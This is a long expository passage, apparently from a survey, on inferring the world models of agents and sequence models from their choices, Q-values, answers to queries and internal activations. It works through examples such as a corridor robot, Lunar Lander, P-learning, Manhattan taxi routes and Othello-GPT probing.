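As the observer raises k, a perfect agent switches to "at most k" at k = 7. Dividing 7 by the 10 tries gives an estimate of 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate can be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. The proof of the general error bound calculates the estimate this way, but the published algorithm subtracts half a success before dividing, which gives 0.65 for the perfect agent.

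Finding the switch takes about four queries if the observer halves the range of k each time. The corridor's table has 18 probabilities, so the whole table takes about 72 queries. The office building's table, with more than five million probabilities, would take about 21 million.

### How accurate the estimate is

If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

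> |p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each try adds two targets to the goal (push right in B, then land in C or not), and the first push adds one more, so ten tries need a depth of 21. For a perfect agent and p = 0.7, the error is at most 0.145. A hundred tries need a depth of 201 and lower the bound to 0.046.

With N tries, n − 1 is 2N, so the bound for a perfect agent is √(p(1 − p)/N). This is the standard error an experimenter would get by watching N real pushes and counting the successes. A perfect agent reveals p more precisely than that, because it switches at the median of X, which is always within one success of the average. With a hundred tries, the error is therefore at most 0.01.

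For imperfect agents, the proof uses a lower bound on the probability of the option chosen. The two options' probabilities add up to 1, so an agent with failure rate δ can pick an option only if its probability is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). This keeps the point where the agent switches options away from the far ends of the distribution, and the one-sided Chebyshev inequality then limits how far that point can be from the average.

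Even an agent that usually fails can reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9, the agent need only do a tenth as well as the best agent. If it does so on goals of 840 tries (a depth of 1,681), the model's error can't exceed 0.05.

Rare events are harder to recover. Suppose the robot drops its parcel once in every 200 pushes, and the observer asks about the number of drops in 100 tries. The chance of no drops at all is 61%, so a perfect agent chooses "at most k" even when k is 0, as it would if drops were impossible, and the observer's estimate is zero. A perfect agent would choose "more than 0" only if the query covered at least 139 tries. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect agents and agents with limited horizons need not have learned every unlikely transition, though an unlikely transition may be the one a safety engineer most wants to know about.

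The bound also implies that if nobody can learn an environment's dynamics accurately, no agent can have a low failure rate on long goals there. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the real world.

### Agents that fail some goals completely

A real agent may do well on most goals of a given depth and fail others outright. The theorem then gives no useful bound, because δ is the failure rate on the worst goal. Richens and colleagues tested whether the method still works in this case. Their environment had 20 states, 5 actions and randomly generated dynamics, with at most 5 possible outcomes for each action in each state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each number of steps.

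The queries were simpler than the one about ten pushes. Each was a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. In the corridor, a perfect agent prefers three successes in a row (a probability of 0.34) to one failure (0.30), but one failure to four successes (0.24). These two choices alone show that p is between 0.682 and 0.724.

The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

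| Maximum goal depth | Agents trained on 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed some goals completely at every depth, but the recovered probabilities were fairly accurate when the agent had enough training. Richens and colleagues also found that the average error fell as agents became able to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case.

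Increasing the depth of the goals beyond about 50 hardly reduced the error. The remaining error seems to come from what the agents had learned. In 10,000 steps, an agent visits each state-action pair about 100 times. If five outcomes were equally likely, estimating their probabilities from 100 visits would give an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the error in the table's last row. The queries therefore seem to have recovered the agents' own world models, including their errors.

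The experiment has a larger weakness as a test of whether capable agents must have models, because each agent already had an explicit one. It estimated the dynamics from its training steps and then computed the best policy for those estimates. The extraction algorithm used only the agent's choices, so the experiment does show that choices can reveal a model, but not what the algorithm would recover from an agent that had learned by trial and error without building one.

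### Agents that care only about the next step

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider agents whose goals must all be met at the next step. They prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work. Suppose the robot is in B and its goal is to be in C one step later. If it pushes right, an observer learns that pushing right is at least as likely to work as pushing left. But the two pushes might be equally likely to work, so the choice fits any probability from 0 to 1.

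Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They consider an agent that maximises a single reward, which depends on the state, and ask how much an observer learns from seeing its policy. If the observer starts out treating all possible dynamics as equally likely, the answer is exactly

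> (number of states) × log₂(number of actions) bits

This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state. It even holds when the agent looks only one step ahead, as long as it might start in any state.

The results are compatible because one is about how much the observer learns and the other is about whether its error can be bounded. Suppose each push in B has an unknown chance of reaching C, and the observer treats all pairs of chances as equally likely. When the robot pushes right, the observer can rule out the half of the pairs in which left is better. It has then learned one bit, and its average estimate for the push right rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But the push right could still have any chance above zero of reaching C, so there is no bound on the error. The second theorem relies on the case of two equally good pushes, which has probability zero under the observer's prior.

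The proof by Harwood and colleagues uses symmetry. Swapping the labels of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of all environments, and exact ties are negligible. The corridor has three cells and two pushes, so there are 2³ = 8 policies. Learning which one is best gives three bits, fewer than it takes to write one probability to two decimal places. In the office building, the best policy gives about 2,378 bits, but the table has millions of entries.

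A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state cannot reveal more, because the formula also gives the number of bits needed to write the policy down. Richens and colleagues can recover the whole table because their agent has a different policy for every goal, and each new query can reveal as much as one more bit. Harwood and colleagues find that class of goals unnatural and prefer ordinary rewards. Their result covers only optimal agents, and they leave open how much a nearly optimal policy reveals.

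### Agents that randomise or can't see the state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose their actions partly at random. The proof requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" succeeds exactly half the time, because the two probabilities add up to 1. The best agent's success probability is at most 1, so the coin-tossing agent's failure rate relative to the best agent is at most one half on these goals, even though it knows nothing about the corridor.

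The guarantee is also weaker when the agent randomises. For p = 0.7, δ = 0.2 and 100 tries, Cifuentes's error bound is 0.081, compared with 0.051 for a deterministic agent. The observer also needs to know which first push the agent is more likely to make, so it has to repeat each query if it sees only one push at a time.

Cifuentes then extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, or none of it. Cifuentes explains that the goals describe the true state, so an agent can achieve one without being aware of it, even if it can't tell A from C. And because there is no deadline, a robot that pushes at random will eventually complete ten tries in B. The robot needs no knowledge after the first push, so that push is the only real decision, and the agent has to make it as well as someone who knows p.

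The extension therefore assumes much of what it proves. Cifuentes points out that a perfect agent would not need to know the underlying environment if the goals described observations instead of true states, and that penalizing delay might make the theorem false. Nobody has yet worked out how much an observer could recover in those more realistic cases.

Cifuentes's third result proves that the runs of successes and failures that Richens and colleagues used in their experiment are enough to recover the world model. These goals are simpler than the original ones. A query about ten tries covers 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure, while a choice between two runs covers only two. Cifuentes also proves that the error shrinks faster with a fixed failure rate below one half. Increasing the depth n from 100 to 10,000 divides the original bound by 10, while an error proportional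 to (log n)/n falls by a factor of 50.

The goals are simpler to state, but they require an agent to choose well between outcomes that will almost certainly never happen. Suppose a robot with a failure rate of 0.3 has to choose between ten failures in a row and a run of successes. It must choose the successes if the run is 32 long and the failures if the run is 36 long, and these two choices determine p to within about 0.01. But ten failures in a row have a probability of about 1 in 170,000, whereas in the query about ten tries the better option always has a probability of at least one half. A small mistake in the robot's model also matters much more with long runs, because it can lead the robot to choose an option many times less likely than the alternative. This may partly explain why every agent in the experiment failed some goals completely.

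### Changing the environment instead of the goal

An observer can also keep the goal fixed and change the surroundings. Levine describes a theorem about this that Richens and Everitt published in 2024. The agent makes one decision, which doesn't affect the variables that determine the result. The observer changes those variables or hides some of them from the agent, and tells it about the change. If the agent still does nearly as well as possible after every such change, its choices determine an approximate causal model of its surroundings.

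Levine illustrates the proof with a choice between two medical treatments. The delivery robot faces a similar choice between a lift and a ramp. Suppose the ramp gets a parcel there on time 60% of the time. The lift does so 90% of the time when the hall is quiet, and with an unknown probability q when it is crowded. The observer arranges for the hall to be crowded with probability α and raises α until the robot switches from the lift to the ramp. If it switches at α = 0.5, the two routes must be equally good at that point, so 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5q = 0.6 and q is 0.3. The observer can find the other probabilities by repeating this with other changes. If the agent is perfect, the observer gets the exact causal structure of everything that affects the result, except in special cases such as exact ties.

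The 2025 theorem cannot recover what causes what in the environment. Suppose the hall is usually crowded when the lift is busy. The table of dynamics gives the probability that the hall will be crowded and the lift busy a minute from now, but it fits equally well whether crowds keep the lift busy or a slow lift causes crowds. The robot can plan its deliveries either way. But if the building's manager closes the hall to visitors, the robot needs to know which explanation is right to predict whether the lift will be free. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changes to the environment takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

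### Whose model is it?

The claim that a competent agent must contain a model long predates these theorems. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues argue that it proves much less than the title claims. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way, and Conant and Ashby call this response a model. But the response can be the same for every state, a problem for which Richens and colleagues cite a 2021 discussion by Wentworth. For example, a spring that always pushes a door shut makes the door's position very predictable, so it would count as a model of the building, even though nobody could use it to predict who will open the door next.

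The spring couldn't pass the test with ten pushes, because an agent that always gives the same answer does badly for some values of k. The value of k at which a good agent switches answers depends on the true probability. The observer also recovers a table that can be used to predict the future, whereas Conant and Ashby's regulator provides only a list of responses.

In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks (not the Brooks whose work on locating robots came up earlier) argued against models. He proposed that the world is its own best model, so a robot can keep looking at its surroundings instead of storing a description of them. The 2025 theorem doesn't refute this for every task. A robot can follow a wall just by looking, and the result about the next step shows that some goals require no knowledge of probabilities. But the robot in A has to commit itself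 before the first try, and it can't tell by looking at the corridor how many of the next ten pushes will work. It could practise first, but then it would be learning p from the world. Harwood and colleagues add that Brooks was arguing against descriptions that engineers write by hand, and that a successful robot might still depend on an implicit model.

The most serious objection is that the observer may be the only one who has a model. Suppose a programmer who knows that p is 0.7 gives the robot a list of answers: "more than k" for k up to 6, and "at most k" from 7 onwards. The robot looks up its answer and follows a fixed routine for the tries. An observer who queries it recovers 0.7, as the theorem guarantees, but the robot never calculates with that number. It could not give the chance of two successes in a row, which anyone who knew p could work out as 0.49.

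Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They prove that the policy encodes a world model but make no claim about whether the agent uses it to plan or in what sense the agent knows anything. Levine makes the same point about the causal theorem, which does not establish how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally. The robot with the list therefore has an implicit world model, even though it never makes predictions.

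A stored list of answers becomes less plausible as the number of goals grows. With ten tries per query, the corridor needs 180 stored answers, ten for each of its 18 probabilities, and the office would need more than 50 million. A system that answered that many queries well, and took up much less space than the list, would probably be computing its answers from shared information, such as the probabilities themselves. This argument is about efficient storage, however, and doesn't follow from the theorem. A researcher could test it by giving the agent a kind of goal it had never met in training, such as reaching C within three pushes. An agent that plans with the probabilities should do well at once, while an agent that relies on a list would have no stored answer to use.

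## Recovering the model an agent acts on when that model is wrong

The observer in the corridor recovered the true chance of a successful push because the robot chose well. An agent with a wrong model of its environment will often choose badly, and its mistakes are evidence of what it expected to happen. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Sergey Levine (2018) studied such mistakes in people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity.

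### Finding the physics that would make the play sensible

Reddy and colleagues infer the dynamics a player believes in by looking for the dynamics that best explain the player's actions. They assume that the player acts almost optimally given those beliefs, and that the observer knows the reward for each task. Counting where each action leads, as R-MAX does, can't recover the player's beliefs, because the next state the player expected may never have occurred.

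The link between beliefs and actions is the Q-value. Q(s, a) is the total future reward that an agent expects after taking action a in state s. Players choose actions with higher Q-values more often:

> P(a | s) = e^Q(s, a) / Σ e^Q(s, a′)

The Q-values in turn depend on T, the dynamics the player believes in:

> Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the value of the next state, which the method computes from that state's Q-values. An algorithm adjusts T and Q together to make the observed actions as likely as possible while the second equation nearly holds.

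Suppose a person steers the corridor robot with two keys. The robot is in B with one move left, and ending in C is worth 3 points. The person presses the left key nine times in ten, so the left key's Q-value must be higher than the other key's by ln 9, or about 2.2. On the last move, a key's Q-value is 3 times the believed chance that it leads to C. The person must think this chance is 2.2/3 = 0.73 higher for the left key, and has probably confused the keys. The choices determine only this difference, so the two believed chances could be 0.73 and 0, or 1 and 0.27.

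Observing a single task isn't enough to identify what an agent believes its actions do, because any behaviour makes sense if the agent believes every action leads straight to the target. Observing several tasks narrows the possibilities, because the same beliefs must then explain attempts to reach different targets. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the believed outcomes to ones that some action could really produce. In a simulated grid, this helped when a user confused the keys in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied from place to place.

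In another simulation, the arrow keys controlled acceleration, but the simulated user acted as though the keys set velocity directly and inertia did not exist. This user oscillated around the target or flew out of bounds. The algorithm recovered both false beliefs.

### Helping people land

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander for 45 rounds on their own and 45 with assistance, in varying order so that practice would not favour either condition. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a separate task. The game's physics has seven settings, including engine power and game speed. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of these settings and estimated how much weight to give each as a description of the players' beliefs. Game speed mattered much more than the other settings, and the speed that best explained the play was slower than the real one. A slower game has weaker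 forces, which fits the impression that players underestimated gravity.

When an assisted player pressed a button, the program calculated where the lander would go if the game's physics worked the way the player believed. It then took the action that came closest to producing that result in the real game. It didn't need information about which site the player was aiming for.

Assisted players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. They also changed their controls faster, taking 84 actions a minute instead of 18. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

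Reddy and colleagues take this success as evidence that the recovered beliefs were accurate, since nobody can check a person's beliefs directly, but it is weaker evidence than the simulations provide. A player who understands the physics but reacts late might also play as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. They did not compare their method with another kind of assistance. The lander's average speed fell by 30% with assistance, so some of the benefit may have come from slowing it down.

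### Working backwards from Q-values

Many artificial agents store Q-values but no explicit model of the dynamics. A researcher may be able to read a trained agent's Q-values directly. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts these values to fit the transitions the agent experiences. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) reverses this with a method called P-learning, which keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts a guess about the dynamics until the two agree. P-learning also needs the agent's policy and the reward for each goal, but no new data from the environment.

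A small maze illustrates what we can and cannot learn from Q-values. From a junction J, cell L is to the left, R is to the right and G is straight ahead. An agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal, which ends the episode, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. The table gives the value of landing in each cell.

| Goal | J | L | R | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach G | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |
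| Reach L | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Suppose the agent has learned only the goal G, and its Q-value for pushing left in J is 0.81. The push could lead to either L or R, because both cells are two steps from G. The agent can therefore navigate perfectly even though its Q-values don't show which cell it will enter. If it has also learned the goal L, its Q-value for pushing left under that goal is 1, which is consistent only with the push leading to L.

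Two goals are enough here if every action has a fixed result, but not if results may be random. Suppose the agent can also wait in J, and waiting has a Q-value of 0.9 for either goal. The Q-values would be the same whether waiting kept the agent in J or sent it to L or G with probability 9/19 each and to R with probability 1/19. A third goal, reaching R, distinguishes these two possibilities, because the Q-value of waiting would be 0.9 if the agent stayed in J but 0.82 if it jumped at random.

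Letcher and colleagues write the general problem as

> MP = Q

M is the table of values, with a row for each goal and a column for each state. P lists the unknown probabilities of the next states after one action in one state, and Q lists that action's Q-values, one for each goal. The simplest version of P-learning starts with a guess P₀ and converges to

> P∞ = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which acts as an ordinary inverse when one exists, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is what the Q-values determine. The second is the part of the initial guess that they can't correct. With only the goal G, for example, every update changes the probabilities of L and R by the same amount. If they start equal, they stay equal, even if pushing left always leads to L.

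The second term disappears when M has full rank, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others. For almost any choice of rewards, M has full rank once there are at least as many goals as states. If actions have fixed results, a single goal is almost always enough, and the maze is an exception only because L and R tie. If results are random, using several discount factors or policies with one goal does not generally replace extra goals.

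P-learning can also return a false model. Suppose someone builds a wall between J and L after training. Until the agent learns about the wall, its Q-values stay the same, and P-learning still finds that pushing left leads to L.

### How many goals the tests needed

Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells. They used each recovered model to plan for goals the agent had never trained on, then measured how well the plans worked in the real grid.

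| Version of FourRooms | Effect of an action | Training goals | Performance on new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Moves the agent in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Moves it in the chosen direction half the time, otherwise 90 degrees to one side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | As in the deterministic version, but four cells send it to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

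The single goal worked because Letcher and colleagues added random noise to the reward for each cell, which breaks ties like the one between L and R. In the windy version, they also constrained the method to assume that an action either moves the agent to a neighbouring cell or leaves it in place. This reduced the number of unknown probabilities for each action from 68 to 5. The teleporting result is more surprising, because the theory guarantees success only with 68 goals.

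Reacher is a simulated two-jointed arm with a continuous state. Four goals for the position of its fingertip were enough to recover an accurate model. Plans made with that model also reached target joint angles and speeds, although the agent had trained only on positions. The recovered model's normalised error was 0.00012, even though the Q-values had an error of 0.57. The model may be accurate despite the error in the Q-values because P-learning depends on how Q-values relate to one another. If all the values away from a goal were 10% too low, the same next state would still satisfy the equation there.

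Across 42 network sizes, Reacher agents that performed better also had more accurate recovered models (rank correlation 0.98). This is strong evidence of a link in this environment, but it doesn't show that more accurate models caused better performance, since a larger network might improve both.

These tests compare the recovered models with the true dynamics, so they provide little evidence of how well P-learning recovers a false belief. A test on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, addresses this more directly. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on positions and another on speeds. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. The agents may have learned the same mistakes, but the extraction could also have introduced them, because it used the same kind of network both times.

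The method doesn't cover agents that see only part of the state or agents that have no Q-values. Letcher and colleagues have not tested it on very large finite environments.

### Questioning a planner

Some systems can answer questions about their plans, so an observer doesn't have to infer everything from their choices or Q-values. In *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, Verma imagines a manager who has bought delivery robots and wants to know whether they understand the job. The manager might ask a human courier whether it is all right to carry refrigerated items in an ordinary bag, and would worry if the courier said yes.

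*Asking the Right Questions* (2019), by Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, automates this kind of interview. Each question gives the system a starting situation and a plan. The system reports how many steps it can carry out before one fails, and what situation it ends in. In one example, a truck and a package are in the same place, and the plan is to load the package, drive to a second place and unload it. If the system can complete only the first step, driving must require more than having the truck there, such as fuel.

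The result is a description of what each action requires and changes, in terms the user has chosen. With only three actions and five facts, such as "the truck has fuel", there are 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, possible descriptions. This is because each fact can appear in each action's description both as a requirement and as an effect, which gives 30 entries, and each entry can be true, false or absent.

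The algorithm therefore compares partial descriptions that leave most entries open. It picks a question to which two of them imply different answers, and the answer eliminates at least one of them along with every complete description that contains it. If each answer rules out at least one value for one entry, 60 answers are enough to leave a single description. In tests with two simulated games, the method recovered the correct model after an average of 201 questions for Sokoban, a box-pushing game, and 252 for Doors.

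These results hold only when actions have fixed outcomes and the system sees the whole state. A later version of the method starts from an old description after a system has changed, which takes fewer questions than starting again. Another version describes broader abilities, such as going to a room, instead of individual key presses. In a user study, people given these broader descriptions predicted a game-playing agent's behaviour faster and more accurately.

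Verma's *Data Efficient Algorithms and Interpretability Requirements for Personalized Assessment* describes its aim as estimating a system's internal model. The method asks the system questions about plans, which the system answers by running each plan in a simulator. If the system also plans with that simulator, its answers will reveal its false assumptions. But if someone else supplied an accurate simulator, the answers show what the actions really do, and the planner may still have a false belief that no question reveals.

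### Judging an agent by its own model

The theorem about recovering dynamics from an agent's choices required the agent to succeed in the real environment. Richens and colleagues also describe a version without this requirement. The agent's policy must still come within the failure rate δ of the best policy, but both policies' chances of success are calculated from the agent's own model of the world. The rest of the theorem is unchanged, except that the algorithm recovers the agent's model instead of the true dynamics, with the same error bound.

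Suppose a push right in B works 70% of the time, but the chance in the robot's model is 40%. The observer again offers a choice between "at most k" and "more than k" successes in ten tries. According to the robot's model, the chance of at most three successes is 38% and the chance of at most four is 63%. The robot therefore switches to "at most k" at k = 4, and the observer's estimate is 40%.

The actual chance of at most four successes is 5%, so at k = 4 the robot has picked the option that almost always fails. Its failure rate is 0.95 by the original definition but zero by its own model. If the observer also finds that 70% of pushes succeed in the real corridor, the difference between that rate and the one the robot assumes is the robot's mistake.

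This version assumes that an agent has a model, so it can't establish that one exists, but the observer can look for signs that the assumption is wrong. For example, a robot that believes the success rate is 40% should switch at k = 8 in a question about 20 tries. If it switches at 15, either the two answers don't come from a single believed probability or the robot isn't choosing well given its beliefs.

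### Beliefs and goals that fit the same behaviour

At least three explanations fit the person who kept pressing the left key. They may have wanted to reach C but confused the keys, which is the only explanation considered so far. They may have known which key was which and wanted to avoid C. Or they may have understood the keys, wanted to reach C and reliably picked the worse option. Recording more of the same choices cannot show which explanation is right.

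*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), by Armstrong and Mindermann, argues that preferring the simplest explanation does not resolve this ambiguity, which Levine also notes. Each method therefore adds a premise.

| Method | Evidence | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Actions on several tasks | The observer knows the rewards, and the person acts almost optimally given their beliefs |
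| P-learning | Q-values and policy | The observer knows the rewards, and the Q-values reflect a single model |
| Interrogation of planners | Reported outcomes of plans | The reports are truthful and come from the model the system plans with |
| Subjective version of Richens's theorem | Choices between goals | The agent has a model and pursues the stated goal nearly as well as that model allows |
| Savage's theorem | Preferences among all available options | The preferences satisfy Savage's axioms |

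Interrogation doesn't require knowing a system's goals, because what a plan would do doesn't depend on whether the system wants the result. Reddy and colleagues need known goals only to recover a person's beliefs, which they can then use to infer the goal of a new task. In a simulated grid where the user confused the keys, a standard method that assumed the user knew the real dynamics failed to learn the user's rewards, but it succeeded when given the recovered beliefs. Estimating beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach.

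A theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage recovers an agent's beliefs and goals together, but it requires much more than a record of the agent's actions. The agent must have a consistent preference between every pair of options, including bets it will never face. If these preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, the agent chooses as though it had one set of probabilities and one scale of values and picked the option with the highest expected value.

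Bets can separate what an agent believes from what it values. Suppose an agent can bet either that a door is open or that a spinner will land in a marked section, and the prize is the same for both bets. If the agent is indifferent between them when the section covers 30% of the spinner, it gives the door a 30% chance of being open. The value of the prize doesn't matter, because it is the same in both bets.

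This reasoning requires the prize to be worth the same whether the door is open or shut. In a bet on the weather, an umbrella would break the corresponding rule because it is worth more in rain. Suppose an agent gives rain a 50% chance and values an umbrella at 2 points in rain and 1 point otherwise. A bet that pays an umbrella if it rains is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. A bet that pays one if a spinner lands in a section covering a share x of it is worth 1.5x points on average. The agent is indifferent when x is 2/3, so an observer who relied on the axiom would conclude that the agent gives rain a 67% chance.

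Richens and colleagues point out that most current AI systems don't satisfy Savage's axioms. They also object that one may be able to fit beliefs and values even to an agent that acts entirely at random, so a successful fit doesn't show that the agent has learned anything about its environment.

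## The street map implied by a model trained on taxi rides

An observer can check whether the predictions of a model that only predicts sequences fit a single environment, even though the model has no goals to set and no Q-values to invert. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Almost all the turns the networks proposed were legal, but the street map implied by their routes contained streets that don't exist.

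### Why a legal turn proves little

Each ride was a string of tokens giving the starting junction, the destination, a compass direction for each step and an end marker. The real map has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues prepared 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that would be shortest if street lengths were adjusted for traffic, and 91 million random walks. They trained separate networks on each set. For pairs of start and destination that were not in the training data, 96% to 99% of the networks' rides were legal from start to finish. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

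A network that always identified exactly which steps were legal would have recovered the map, but being nearly always right is much weaker evidence that it has. Vafa and colleagues describe a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which two players take turns dropping discs until it is full. A model that picks a column at random uses no information about the grid, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are seldom full.

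### Two tests on a map of four junctions

An invented town illustrates what a better test has to do. Its four junctions form a square, with two-way streets along every side except the bottom. Every ride starts at junction D.

| Junction | Corner | Legal steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bottom left | North to D |
| B | Bottom right | North to C |
| C | Top right | West to D, south to B |
| D | Top left | East to C, south to A |

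Suppose a network proposes a step north after a step south, and a step south otherwise. Every step it proposes is legal, but it can't distinguish A from B.

The first test, sequence compression, compares two routes to the same place. "East" and "south, north, east" both end at C, so the network should allow the same continuations after each. If it allows a step west after one route but not after the other, it fails.

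The second test, sequence distinction, compares routes to different places. "South" ends at A and "east, south" ends at B. The only legal step from either junction is north, so a single step can't separate them, but "north, east" is legal from A and not from B. Among continuations of up to five steps, only "north, east" and "north, south, north, east" are legal from A and become illegal from B only at the last step. Recall is the share of these two that the network allows from A and rejects from B. Precision is the share of the continuations the network treats as separating A from B that actually separate them.

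The network with one rule passes the compression test because it treats all routes with the same last step alike, but its recall is zero. A network that had memorised each ride separately might fail the compression test but have high recall, so both tests are necessary.

The table gives the results for Manhattan. A perfect score is 1. The table includes an older test that uses a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the current junction from the network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing a route.

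| Training routes | Legal next step | Junction read by probe | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varying traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks almost always distinguished different places, but for half of the states it did not treat two routes to the same state as equivalent. The second result is less bad than it sounds because the test was strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations of one route and checked whether the network gave every step a probability above 1% when the continuations followed the other route. A single step that failed this check gave the pair of routes a score of zero. If each continuation had 50 steps and failures were independent, one failure in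 about 2,200 steps would produce a score of 50%. When the test covered only the next step, the same network scored 100%.

The exact scores also differ between versions of the study. The first version, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit* (2024), gave compression scores of 0.19, 0.07 and 0.68, but the ranking of the three networks and the conclusion are the same.

### Impossible streets and forced detours

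To draw the implied map, Vafa and colleagues kept the real junctions and used an algorithm to add streets as needed to fit 6,400 of a network's rides. The algorithm used a real street wherever one fitted. When no real street allowed a ride's next step, it added the false street that let the ride continue legally for longest, within limits on the street's length and the number of streets at each junction.

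For the network trained on random walks, the map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. The algorithm determined where each false street went, so this is only one possible map. But Vafa and colleagues also took rides from the real map, added random mistakes at the network's own error rate, and drew a map from those. That map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random mistakes don't explain the network's map.

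They then forced the networks to take detours by sometimes replacing the proposed step with a random legal one that still left a legal route to the destination. The table shows the share of rides that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varying traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
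| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Rides in the shortest-route training data average about 38 steps. At that length, a 1% chance of a detour at each step affects roughly 32% of rides. The share of valid rides in the first row fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour seems to have made most of the affected rides invalid. Training data made up only of shortest routes has no examples of a ride recovering from a wrong turn, whereas random walks contain many wrong turns.

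*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) qualified these results. It retested the taxi task with a network about the same size as the smaller of the two used in 2024, but with 48 narrow layers instead of 12 wide ones. The extra depth improved performance substantially. The retest also avoided trips that needed longer planning than the training rides, since even a network with a good map might fail those. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because the 2024 network trained on routes with varying traffic also had 48 layers, and it had the lowest compression score.

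### Reading an Othello board from a network

The best-known evidence that sequence models do form world models comes from an earlier paper, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on the board game Othello. Players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The network received only a list of the squares played, not the board or the rules.

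After training on 20 million random legal games, Othello-GPT's top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues also chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained a version without any games that began with it. That version's error rate was 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the board in the network's activations. They recorded the activations partway through many games and trained a small classifier to predict from them whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares in positions held back from training. The same kind of probe misclassified about 25% or more when applied to an untrained network. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, always misclassified at least 20% of squares, so Li and colleagues concluded that the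 network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), revised that conclusion. It found that linear probes work if they are trained to classify discs as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white. The first linear probes failed because converting between the two descriptions requires combining a disc's owner with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.

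### From decoding to use

A successful probe shows that activations contain information, not that the network uses it. The delivery robot might store the time of day because its camera stamps every image. A probe could then work out whether the night guard was on duty, even if the time had no effect on what the robot did. A flexible probe may also compute some of the information itself, for example by working out the board from a record of the moves. Probing the taxi networks gave misleading results. The probe identified the right junction at least 91% of the time, even in networks that rarely treated two routes to the same junction alike.

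Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations to see whether the moves changed too:

1. They chose a position and one disc to change, for example from white to black.
2. They adjusted the activations x in small steps, x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, until the probe read the altered board. L is the probe's error measured against the altered board, and α sets the step size.
3. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers also draw on unaltered activations and partly restore the original disc.
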